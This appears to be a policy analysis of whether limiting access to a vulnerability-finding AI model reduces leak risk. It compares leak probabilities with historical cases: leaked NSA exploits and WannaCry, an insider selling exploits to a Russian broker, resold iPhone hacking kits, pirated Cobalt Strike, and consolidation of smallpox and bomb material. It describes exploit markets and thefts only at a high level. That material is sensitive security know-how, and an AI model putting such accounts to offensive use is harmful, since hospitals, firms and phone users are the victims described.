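On 29 April, eight days after Bloomberg's story about the Discord group, an anonymous administration official said the government opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to roughly 70 more companies and organisations, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The plan would have brought the total to about 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives two reasons for the objection, security and computing capacity, of which only security relates to leaks. Anthropic declined to comment.

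The simple formula reproduces the security objection. If each organisation has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% with 50 organisations and 70% with 120. In June, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic expanded access well beyond the disputed plan. This brought the total to about 200 organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), and with that many the formula gives 87%.

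To keep the risk at 39% with 200 organisations, each one's chance of leaking would have to fall from 1% to about 0.25%. Anthropic's security requirements for the newcomers were a sensible response, but they are very unlikely to have cut the average holder's chance of leaking by three quarters. No requirement on customers would have stopped the April incident, which began with a vendor.

The formula also leaves out what each new holder contributes. By June, according to Anthropic, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, an average of about 200 each. The company said the main difficulty was now checking, disclosing and fixing flaws rather than finding them. This weakens the case for adding organisations that would only report more bugs in other people's software, but strengthens it for those that maintain important software themselves, as many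 of the June partners did.

In the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an American official said that the model had identified flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours during a test with intelligence agencies. The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

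The same report describes a letter from more than 100 cybersecurity experts, who objected when the government barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons, but "not uniquely good at these tasks". If they were right, exclusivity added little to what a thief could gain, so giving more people access would have done little to reduce that gain. More holders would still have meant more logins to steal, but each stolen login would have mattered less than if the models had been uniquely capable.

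### Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008, Microsoft has been deciding how many security companies to trust with early details of flaws in its products. Its Active Protections Program, or MAPP, shares the details so that these companies can update their own products to protect customers, as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) explains. Each additional holder brings a large benefit, because one antivirus company can protect millions of computers. But once Microsoft sends the details, it can't log how a partner uses them or take them back. In this respect, a MAPP leak is more like stolen model weights than a hijacked account, though the details lose most of their value when customers install the patch.

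The programme had a leak in March 2012, when code that exploited a flaw in Windows' Remote Desktop feature appeared on a Chinese website within days of the patch. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognised data he had submitted with his original report, and Microsoft acknowledged that the code seemed to match information it had given to MAPP partners. In May Microsoft expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its non-disclosure agreement.

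The suspicions in 2025 concerned SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. A Vietnamese researcher demonstrated the main flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin in May and won $100,000 for it. Attackers began probing SharePoint servers on 7 July, hours after some MAPP partners received the details, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. Microsoft released a patch the next day. It blamed the attacks on two groups linked to the Chinese state, which it calls Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and a third group based in China. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* cited a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak from the programme.

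The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that a partner leaked. Other people had known about the flaw since May, and the attackers could have found it themselves. A leak also wouldn't explain all of the damage. ProPublica reported that the attackers got around the first patch and Microsoft had to issue another, so some victims may have lost more from the weak patch than from the attackers' head start. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025) reports that the attacks compromised dozens of government agencies and companies.

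Microsoft kept the programme going but limited access for companies in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", which would include China. These companies now receive a general written description of a flaw instead of proof-of-concept code that demonstrates how to exploit it, according to Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*.

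This approach makes sense if some holders are much more likely to leak than others. Suppose that 39 partners each have a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year and one has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one leak is about 34%. Removing one of the safer partners hardly changes it, while removing the risky one cuts it to about 18%. Microsoft's rule also has the advantage of not requiring anyone to guess which companies are dishonest. An honest partner may still leak the secret if it has to pass information to its government.

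Microsoft's rule may, however, delay protection for customers of the affected companies, because those companies have to work out from a description what others can test with code. A skilled reader can also still learn from a description roughly where to look, so the rule makes a leak less valuable but doesn't make it worthless.

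## What happened to hoarded exploits and restricted hacking tools

Microsoft's partners learn about a flaw shortly before the patch comes out, but intelligence agencies and their suppliers keep some flaws secret for years so that they can exploit them. These hoards are probably the closest precedent for a restricted AI model, because exploits are digital, easy to copy and useful to defenders as well as attackers, and at first only a few organisations have them.

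A hoarder of exploits wants a software flaw to stay open, while a company that runs Mythos on its own code wants to close it. A hoarder can also give up an exploit safely by reporting the flaw to the software's maker, since a patch destroys most of the exploit's value, but no patch makes a dangerous AI model stop working.

### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some hacking tools and offered to auction others. The tools came from the Equation Group, a hacking team that researchers had linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The auction attracted hardly any money. On 14 April 2017 the Shadow Brokers published free tools for breaking into Windows computers. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network and could take over a computer without its user clicking on anything.

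Nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Former officials told Nakashima and Timberg of the Washington Post in May 2017 that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years. They said it had produced a great deal of intelligence and that some officials wondered whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep from Microsoft. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.

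Outsiders had obtained at least one NSA tool earlier, possibly without stealing it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China was using its own version of the tool by March 2016. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt it after observing an NSA attack. An agency can therefore lose exclusive control of an exploit just by using it. This risk is smaller for AI models, since the victim of an AI-assisted attack may capture the exploit but not the model that wrote it.

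### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 12 May 2017, four weeks after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a program called WannaCry began using it to spread between computers. WannaCry encrypted files and demanded a ransom. Europol estimated that within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of the 236 NHS trusts that ran hospitals and other health services in England. The UK's National Audit Office found that the infected organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. The British health department later put the cost to the NHS at £92 million. Global estimates are much rougher. Cyence, which modelled cyber risk for insurers, suggested $4 billion within days of the attack, while others put the losses in the hundreds of millions. The total could have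 been higher if a researcher, Marcus Hutchins, had not found a way on the first day to stop the program from spreading.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military hackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread through the networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their files. Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) gives the best-known loss estimate, more than $10 billion, from a White House assessment confirmed by Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser. The companies' own figures included about $870 million at the drug maker Merck, $400 million at FedEx and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk.

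The theft was only partly responsible for these losses. WannaCry came two months after the patch, so prompt updates would have prevented most of its damage. NotPetya also collected passwords from the computers it infected and used them to log in to others, including patched ones, so it would have done some of its damage without any NSA tools.

Skilled attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Even if the Shadow Brokers had published nothing, someone could have compared Windows before and after the March update and built an exploit from the difference. The leak saved attackers this work, but that saving was worth more in 2017 than it would be now. When Epoch AI had an open-weight model build exploits from Firefox's fixes, each one cost about $1,000. If attackers can do this as cheaply for other software, leaking an exploit for a patched flaw adds less danger, and slow patching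 matters more.

By the time of WannaCry, anyone could download EternalBlue, so it was no longer exclusive. It caused damage because it still worked on computers that people had not updated. This resembles a thief publishing a model's weights, except that the alternative to secrecy was telling Microsoft about the flaw. If the NSA had done that in 2012, nearly every computer would probably have had the patch by 2017. The case is therefore strong evidence against keeping a flaw secret for five years, but weaker evidence against restricting a tool that its holders use to fix flaws.

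### The executive who sold exploits

Peter Williams worked for Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits for the US government and its allies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. In February 2026 a US court sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million. On the same day the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker (Operation Zero) and its owner.

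An attacker who can buy a secret from an insider may pay far less than it is worth to its holder. Williams's contracts promised him more than $4 million in total, but the only payments confirmed in court documents are upfront ones totaling over $1.3 million, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. He admitted that his actions had cost Trenchant $35 million. The basis for that figure isn't public, and his lawyer complained that he had little chance to challenge the company's account of its losses. If that figure is roughly right, the confirmed payments were about 4% of Trenchant's loss.

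Trenchant stored its code on a network with no internet connection to keep outsiders away, but Williams had authorised access and copied the files to a portable drive. In October 2024 the company learned that a foreign broker was selling one of its components. Williams became general manager that month, and Trenchant had him oversee the person running its internal investigation, which concluded that nobody had broken into the secure network. In June 2025 Williams agreed to sell another exploit for $500,000, and days later he met the FBI to discuss the thefts.

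Background checks would have had trouble catching him. He had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's equivalent of the NSA, before he joined the company that became Trenchant. Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that he explained he had been suffering from anxiety, burnout, years of depression and money problems when he decided to steal. This explanation comes from a convicted man, but it is plausible, and such problems can develop after an employer has approved someone.

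In April 2022 he contacted Operation Zero himself, under the name John Taylor, so the broker doesn't seem to have needed to recruit him. Because it advertised that it bought exploits, it could wait for an employee of one of the few holders to get in touch. This supports the claim that scarcity creates pressure on holders, though the pressure came from a standing offer of money and not from an attack on Trenchant.

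The Treasury says Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one unauthorised user. Williams noticed that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, but he kept selling.

### What buyers pay for secrecy

Brokers publish the prices they offer for exploits, and the highest are for phones. According to SecurityWeek, Operation Zero offers tens of millions of dollars for Android and iOS exploits. In 2024, Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, offered $5–7 million for a way to break into an iPhone. Apple also buys reports of such flaws so that it can fix them, and in 2025 it raised its top award to $2 million before bonuses.

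Prices in actual contracts are better evidence than advertised prices, because advertised prices are maximums for complete attacks and brokers benefit from attracting attention. Williams's first contract was for about $240,000. One he signed in December 2023 promised $2 million, which, according to the court documents, was consistent with an offer the broker had advertised that September. The price for all eight components was a little over $4 million, or roughly $500,000 each.

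Williams received part of the price once the broker had confirmed that the code worked, and more if it kept working. The $500,000 contract provided for $300,000 upfront and two later payments of $100,000 each. In another case, he agreed to provide at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. A patch could make the code useless at any time, so the buyer had good reason to pay in instalments.

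This is direct evidence that people pay for a capability that others haven't found or fixed. We know less about how much of the price is for secrecy alone, because an exploit is also expensive to build. A buyer might pay $2 million partly to avoid employing a team of specialists for a year. If AI makes that work cheaper, the price of an ordinary exploit could fall even if buyers value secrecy as much as before.

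### An iPhone kit passes from spies to thieves

Some hacking tools remain valuable long after their first users have finished with them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that Google saw three users deploy during 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using it against carefully chosen targets. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group placed it on hacked Ukrainian websites, where it attacked only selected visitors from one area. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China was using it on many fake financial websites to attack any visitor with a vulnerable iPhone. The criminals' version looked for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details.

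Google doesn't know how the kit moved from one user to the next, but thinks its spread suggests "an active market for 'second hand' zero-day exploits". The total number of victims is uncertain, but Spencer Parker of iVerify, which sells phone security software, told CyberScoop that the attack had affected at least 42,000 devices.

The original developer is unknown too, though several signs point to the United States. The code contains extensive notes in native English. Kaspersky (2026), the Russian security company, found that the kit was an updated version of tools from Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign it had uncovered in 2023. The company was confident that the same author had written the most deeply embedded exploits in both. The Russian government had blamed the US for that campaign, and the NSA declined to comment. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) states outright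 that the US built the kit and that someone later leaked or stole it.

Google published its findings a week after Williams's sentencing, and press reports have linked the kit to Trenchant. Nobody has officially confirmed that he sold any part of Coruna. Google didn't mention him in its account, and there is no list of the tools he stole in the public court records. If the link were confirmed, it would connect one insider at a small supplier to thousands of hacked phones. Without that confirmation, the two cases are separate pieces of evidence.

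As with WannaCry, most of the known harm came after a fix was available. Coruna works only on iOS versions up to 17.2.1, which was released in December 2023. In February 2025, Google saw the kit using a flaw that Apple had patched more than a year earlier. Like a ransomware gang, the thieves needed only enough victims who hadn't updated.

A second kit, DarkSword, spread even faster. Researchers disclosed it in March 2026, and a newer version appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week. Jacobs, in *New iPhone spyware Darksword spread through hacked websites, putting millions at risk*, reports an estimate that 220 to 270 million iPhones were still running old, potentially vulnerable software. By November, three-quarters of the infections iVerify was detecting came from criminals seeking logins or cryptocurrency, according to Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026).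 An Instagram advertisement infected one user's phone when it loaded, and the same person later clicked a link that delivered a different version from a separate group.

iVerify put the rate of spyware infection at about 1.07 per 1,000 consumer iPhones it monitored, which it called a conservative estimate. People who install a security app may differ from other iPhone owners, so the figure may not apply to everyone. The criminals' investment is easier to see. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, tied more than 480 advertising domains to a single operation that used kits from the Coruna and DarkSword families and targeted people in over 47 countries.

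In the contest model, a stolen capability is worth what one thief gains from it. But these kits passed through several owners, and the number of victims seems to have grown as the kits became less exclusive. An estimate of the harm from a theft therefore has to include the harm done by later owners, who may get the tool cheaply. Later owners of a stolen AI model would probably add less harm, because open-weight models catch up.

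### Cobalt Strike and its pirates

Most restricted hacking tools are much less secret than these. Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012, lets security testers imitate an intruder already inside a company's network. Its owner, the American company Fortra, screens customers before selling them a licence, but the program runs on the customer's own computers, so anyone who gets a copy and removes the licence check can pass it on. Criminals have been downloading pirated copies from illegal marketplaces for years.

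Microsoft says criminals used one of those copies in the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's public health service, in which they took over more than 80% of its IT system. Microsoft also counted attempts to infect roughly 1.5 million devices with pirated copies over two years. Fortra's screening couldn't prevent this because the criminals weren't its customers.

In 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for health organisations, began a joint campaign against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike. They couldn't delete a copy from a criminal's computer, but an attacker who uses Cobalt Strike needs a server to control the victims' machines. The partners went to court to seize the internet addresses of these servers and asked hosting companies to shut others down. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they took control of more than 200 domains. The time between detecting an unauthorised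 server and shutting it down fell to less than a week in the US and less than two weeks worldwide.

Police joined the effort through Operation Morpheus, led by the UK's National Crime Agency. In one week of June 2024, according to Europol, the operation reported 690 internet addresses linked to criminal use of the tool, and service providers took down 593 of them.

The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that the number of unauthorised copies in use fell by 80% over two years. This is Fortra's own count and can include only detected copies, so the number would also have fallen if criminals had hidden their servers better.

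Even if the number of pirated copies really fell by 80%, attacks may not have fallen by as much. HEAL Security's *Cobalt Strike abuse in the wild drops 80%, says Fortra* credits the campaign with significantly reducing attacks on healthcare, but the count of copies is not evidence of that. The displacement problem applies here too, because some attackers had already moved to good substitutes: Sliver, a free program for the same purpose, and Brute Ratel, a commercial rival that criminals also pirated.

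Hardly any of Cobalt Strike's value to criminals comes from exclusivity, since thousands of legitimate testers have it and defenders know it well. Criminals pirated it anyway because it is reliable and saves them work. Giving more people access to a tool therefore does not necessarily remove the motive to steal it. Hosted access would have been a better defence than customer screening.

### How often two people find the same flaw

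The case for keeping a flaw secret depends partly on whether others will find it anyway. If nobody else ever would, telling the software's maker protects users only against someone stealing the flaw from the hoarder. But when someone else is likely to find it within a year, secrecy leaves everyone exposed and gives the hoarder little time as its only holder.

Two studies from 2017 give very different rates of rediscovery. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied about 200 exploits that a private group had collected over 14 years. They estimated that outsiders had discovered and publicly disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws after a year. An exploit and its flaw survived for 6.9 years on average before becoming public.

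In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined more than 4,300 reported flaws in widely used software, including the Chrome and Firefox browsers and Android. They estimated that for 15–20% of flaws, a second person independently reported the same flaw within a year.

The studies counted different events. If a foreign intelligence agency finds a flaw that is also in an American hoard and keeps it secret, the flaw still counts as undiscovered in RAND's data, so RAND's rate is best read as a lower bound on how often anyone else finds a hoarded flaw. Herr and colleagues could count a duplicate report even if the public heard about the flaw only once.

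The two studies also covered different kinds of flaws. A professional hoarder looks for flaws that will last, and the private group's exploits were good enough to build a business on. The reports that Herr and colleagues studied concerned software that many researchers were examining at the same time, often with the same automated tools and in the hope of a reward. The higher rate may therefore be right for a flaw in Chrome but too high for one deep inside an industrial control system.

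The table shows how much this matters over several years. It assumes that each rate stays constant and the flaws are independent. The last row uses a hypothetical rate for a world where AI finds flaws much faster.

| Share of flaws that others find each year | Found after 3 years | Found after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 16% | 25% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low end) | 39% | 56% |
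| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high end) | 49% | 67% |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 88% | 97% |

EternalBlue stayed secret for about five years. Three out of four flaws would stay secret that long at RAND's rediscovery rate, and one out of three would at the highest rate from Herr and colleagues, so the NSA's experience is compatible with both studies.

AI has probably raised the rate since 2017, but nobody seems to have repeated either study with 2026 models. The evidence is indirect. Anthropic's early partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, some of which may well have been in somebody's hoard. Teams that use the same model will probably also find more of the same flaws.

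A new count of duplicate reports might not show the change. If AI models find thousands of flaws that no person would have found, most of those reports will have no duplicate, so the share of duplicates could fall even while hoarders lose their secrets faster. An intelligence agency could run a better test by checking its own list of flaws against those others have disclosed since April 2026, but it is unlikely to publish the result.

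If the rate has risen a lot, a list of secret flaws is worth less to a thief than before, because much of it will be useless within a year or two. A model that can find new flaws holds its value better. AI may therefore be making the holders of the best exploit-building tools more attractive targets than the holders of exploits, which is what critics of restricted access fear. The same change gives governments more reason to report flaws to the software's maker instead of hoarding them.

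### The hoards nobody hears about

As with cryptocurrency exchanges, the known cases are a biased sample, because governments that keep their exploits safe don't announce it. At least four hoards are known to have leaked between 2015 and 2025. The NSA and Trenchant each lost one. The other two belonged to Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company that lost 400 gigabytes of files in 2015, and the CIA, whose hacking documents WikiLeaks published in 2017.

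We can't estimate the probability of a leak from four leaks without knowing how many hoards there were. If 20 governments and companies held serious collections of exploits during that decade, one in five leaked, and a theft would have to do more than five times as much harm as wider release for restriction to be the worse policy. If 100 did, 4% leaked, and a theft would have to do more than 25 times as much harm. No public count of hoards is good enough to choose between these figures.

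Some leaks are also missing from the count. Trenchant took two and a half years to learn that its tools were leaking, and a more discreet buyer might have kept the secret for longer. If one intelligence agency copied another's hoard and never used it carelessly, nobody outside the agencies would know.

Like the frequency of these thefts and leaks, the harm they cause is hard to average. The CIA leak consisted largely of documents about tools, and nothing like WannaCry followed it. In December 2020 the security company FireEye disclosed that hackers had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences. The same day, it published instructions for detecting the tools and said it had seen no sign of anyone using them. The tools contained no zero-days, so FireEye could help defenders prepare without waiting for a software company to write a patch.

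## What happened when pathogens and nuclear material were consolidated

Governments set out to reduce the number of places that hold smallpox virus or the material for nuclear weapons, which they never did for exploit hoards, and they kept count. These cases therefore allow a rough before-and-after test of having fewer holders. The comparison with exploits is imperfect, because pathogens can escape by accident as well as through theft, and uranium can't be sent electronically.

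### Smallpox goes from 75 laboratories to two

The World Health Organization puts the death rate from smallpox at up to 30%. Its vaccination campaign ended natural transmission, with the last such case in Somalia in October 1977. After that, the main danger was the virus stored in laboratory freezers.

At first nobody knew how many laboratories had the smallpox virus. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter in WHO's official history of the smallpox eradication campaign, reports that WHO asked governments and the directors of 823 laboratories, and found that 75 laboratories had held the virus in 1975. In 1976 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, urged every laboratory that didn't need its stock to destroy it. The number of laboratories with the virus fell to 18 in July 1977, 13 at the end of 1978, and seven a year later. By the end of 1983 only two still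 had it, the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta and the Research Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow.

Most laboratories lost little by giving up the virus. Many had kept it only to compare with suspicious samples from patients, and they no longer needed it once the disease was gone. A company that uses Mythos every day to find flaws in its own software would lose a lot more.

The best-known argument for consolidation is the 1978 smallpox outbreak in Birmingham, England. Janet Parker, a medical photographer, worked above a smallpox laboratory at the university's medical school. She fell ill in August and died in September. Her mother caught the disease from her and survived. Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, killed himself. Official investigators thought the virus had travelled through an air duct, but a court later acquitted the university of breaking safety law, and the route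 remains uncertain.

Smallpox had also escaped from a London laboratory in 1973, when a worker caught it and two people visiting the hospital where she was first treated became infected and died, according to the campaign group Third World Network. After the Birmingham escape, Arita and Breman (1979) warned in *Evaluation of smallpox vaccination policy* that the stocks in at least 12 laboratories were a real danger to eradication. Five of the eight European laboratories that still had the virus at the end of 1978 gave it up within a year. But the number of laboratories holding it worldwide had already fallen from 75 to 18 before Parker fell ill, so her death sped up an existing policy.

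### Why fewer smallpox laboratories were safer

The smallpox virus became more dangerous as the number of holders fell, but because vaccination ended, not because laboratories closed. In 1969 advisers to WHO thought smallpox a poor weapon for a large-scale attack on countries that vaccinated regularly. By 1987 no country did, and each year fewer people were immune. A terrorist with the virus could do roughly as much harm whether two laboratories had it or 75. In the terms used earlier, nearly all of the prize was usefulness rather than exclusivity, so the first step of the concentration claim fails for smallpox.

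Each holder became much better protected. WHO's 1969 guidance suggested little more than a separate room with a vestibule. Ten years later, staff in Atlanta handled the smallpox virus in sealed cabinets inside a laboratory with filtered air, and had to shower on the way out. In Moscow, the director kept the key. Each centre took more than three years to build and test its new facilities, and all research with the live virus stopped during that time. Seventy-five laboratories would be unlikely to do the same.

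Neither repository has had a publicly known escape or theft of the virus since 1983. But even if each had a 1% chance of a leak every year, they would have about a 42% chance of such a record over those 86 laboratory-years, so it doesn't show that they are extremely safe. Reducing the number of laboratories still made a leak much less likely by itself. If every laboratory had a 1% chance of a leak each year, at least one of the original 75 would leak in about 53% of years, compared with about 2% for the two repositories.

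### Holders who weren't on the list

WHO's count of 75 laboratories holding smallpox virus was too low. Several virologists declared in good faith that they had none and later found some. In 1979, forgotten stocks turned up in California and Tanzania. Other scientists had misidentified the virus. Between 1964 and 1975, laboratories in the Netherlands and Moscow reported finding "whitepox", apparently a new virus from animals. DNA analysis later showed that the samples were smallpox virus, which had most likely contaminated the cultures.

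The WHO chapter, written in 1987, warned that more smallpox vials could be lying forgotten in freezers, but considered the danger very small. On 1 July 2014, government scientists found six vials labelled as smallpox, dating from around the 1950s, in a storage room on the US National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland. Tests in Atlanta showed that at least two still contained live virus. For three decades, the official list of two locations had omitted at least one other.

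This find is weak evidence about theft, because a thief can't look for something nobody remembers exists. It is better evidence that inventories can miss things. A developer may lose track of a backup copy of a model's weights, as these laboratories lost track of their vials, and would then not know to guard it.

One of the official holders may have been a more serious problem. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the US in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had produced tonnes of smallpox for weapons. Outsiders have not been able to confirm all of his account. If it is broadly right, WHO had left one of the last two stocks with a government that was secretly preparing to use the virus. WHO still arranges inspections of both repositories and reviews proposed research there. Inspectors can check whether a laboratory is well run, but not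 what its government is doing elsewhere.

### Whether to destroy the last stocks

In 1986 a WHO committee recommended destroying all remaining stocks of the smallpox virus in October 1987. In 1996 the World Health Assembly set a new date, June 1999, but later allowed the two repositories to keep the virus temporarily for research. Both still have it, and the Russian stock is now at Vector, a research centre in Siberia.

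The case for destroying the remaining smallpox stocks is that a virus that no longer exists can't escape or be stolen. By the 1980s scientists had also copied all of the virus's DNA in harmless fragments, so they could do much of their work without the live virus. The virologist Wolfgang Joklik argued for keeping the stocks in *The Remaining Smallpox Virus Stocks Are Too Valuable To Be Destroyed*. Peter Jahrling, an adviser to the US Army's infectious disease institute, worried about undeclared stocks. "If smallpox is outlawed, only outlaws will have smallpox," he says in *Smallpox on death row, but research is yielding fruit*.

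Jahrling's point is close to the argument that defenders need Mythos because attackers will have something like it. The argument is weaker for smallpox, since the vaccine is made from a different virus, vaccinia, and doctors can vaccinate people without having any smallpox. Live smallpox virus is mainly useful for checking that new drugs and vaccines work against it. A software company has no such substitute if only the restricted model can find the flaws in its software.

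Destroying the stocks would also achieve less now than it once would have. The WHO chapter noted that molecular biologists could, with considerable effort, rebuild the virus from copied DNA. Scientists published the virus's full genetic sequence in the 1990s. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had made horsepox, a related virus, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. If a skilled team can start from a published sequence, guarding the two stocks is much less effective.

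### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone sent at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. About 10,000 more took antibiotics as a precaution, and one contaminated mail centre in New Jersey stayed closed until 2005.

The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters were sent by a biodefence researcher with authorised access to the spores. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), Bruce Ivins, who worked at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had acted alone. Investigators identified the spores as the Ames strain, then used genetic tests to trace them to a single batch, RMR-1029, in a flask that Ivins had created and looked after. They ruled out the other people with access to it, partly by checking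 alibis and laboratory records, and pointed to Ivins's unusual hours in the laboratory just before each mailing. As a motive, they suggested that his life's work on anthrax vaccines, which an attack would make more urgent, seemed headed for failure unless something unexpected happened.

Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. The FBI had earlier pursued another former researcher at the institute, Steven Hatfill, who had had access to the Ames strain but never to that flask. The government later paid him millions of dollars to settle his lawsuit.

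A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the laboratory work in 2011. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with RMR-1029 as the source, but that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The spores in the letters and those in the flask shared several rare mutations. The strength of that link depended on how often the same mixture could arise in another batch, and the committee saw serious limits to estimating this. It did not judge Ivins's guilt, since most of the case against him was not scientific. The FBI replied that it had never relied on the science alone.

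If the FBI was right about Ivins, restricting anthrax to fewer holders would have helped only if it had excluded him or his institute, one of the country's leading centres for anthrax research. He already had access to the anthrax, so he would not have needed to steal it from another holder. The short list of people with access did help the investigation, though it still took seven years. Investigators had considered more than 1,000 possible suspects before the genetic work narrowed the field.

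### Stricter rules and more laboratories

A 2002 law required American organisations to register before possessing certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and the people who handle them to pass an FBI check. Earlier rules had mainly covered transfers between laboratories. After a 2010 executive order, officials put the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, in a top tier. Laboratories must now also assess whether people are suitable to work with these agents, and keep monitoring the people who do.

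The number of laboratories grew at the same time, because the government was paying for much more research on vaccines and treatments. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 415 registered laboratories at biosafety level 3 in 2004 and 1,362 in 2008. (Levels 3 and 4, the two highest, are for work with pathogens that can cause serious or deadly disease, often through the air.) The US therefore increased the number of places where an insider could work after an attack that it blamed on an insider. Like Anthropic when it expanded Glasswing, the government was betting that the defensive work would be worth the extra risk.

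The expansion has since stopped. The number of organisations registered with the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the rules, has mostly fallen since 2015. At the end of 2024 there were 230, of which 181 had approval to work at level 3 and eight at level 4. An organisation can have many laboratories, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

In 2024 the programme received nine reports of losses, 273 of releases and none of theft. A release here usually means that a worker may have been exposed, for example through a needle injury or a spill. None of the releases made anyone ill. One of the nine losses was later recovered, and the other eight were record-keeping problems, such as staff destroying a sample without updating the inventory.

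Unregistered laboratories reported 190 of the 273 releases, and 876 of the 945 people who received medical attention afterwards. Many of these laboratories test samples from patients and learn that they have a dangerous pathogen only after someone has handled it, so registration can't stop them from becoming holders by accident.

These figures are reassuring about theft by outsiders, but less so about theft by insiders. An insider can take a little of a culture and regrow it elsewhere, leaving the original in place, so the inventory may show nothing wrong. The FBI check, an electronic search of records, barred 18 people in 2024, 13 of them because of their immigration status or a criminal conviction. The programme granted 4,210 approvals that year. Ivins's emails described worsening mental health problems, which such a search would not necessarily have found. The newer suitability rules respond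 more directly to his case.

It is also unclear whether releases are becoming more common. The USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress on Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents* (2007) counted only 83 incidents of all kinds in nearly four years, but laboratories may have reported a smaller share of them in the programme's early days.

### Fewer places with bomb material

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and making either is the hardest part of building one. The world had about 1,810 tonnes of the two at the start of 2025, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials (*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*, 2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount needed for one bomb, which is about one part in 50,000 of the world's highly enriched uranium.

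Security specialists prefer fewer sites because a thief needs so little material. A research reactor with 25 kilograms has enough for a first bomb, so a store with 100 tonnes is not 4,000 times as attractive. Moving the reactor's uranium to the store therefore removes one target and makes the other only slightly more attractive, so the weakest-link calculation applies almost directly. Consolidation also saves money on guards, and a university reactor could rarely afford the protection of a weapons store. The shipment can be attacked, but that danger lasts days, while the reactor would have needed guarding for decades.

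The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, publishes an index of how well countries protect this material. NTI (2012) counted 32 countries with at least a kilogram. Two years later there were 25, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2014) listed seven countries that had removed all or most of their material, including Mexico, Sweden and Vietnam. The count had fallen to 22 in NTI (2020) and was unchanged in the 2026 edition.

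NTI's index treats a larger number of sites in a country as a greater risk. According to Security Magazine's *Report Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security* (2012), the United States came 13th in the first edition and would have come second if it had not had so many sites. The difference shows how much weight specialists put on the number of sites, but it isn't evidence that more sites create more risk, because NTI built that assumption into the score.

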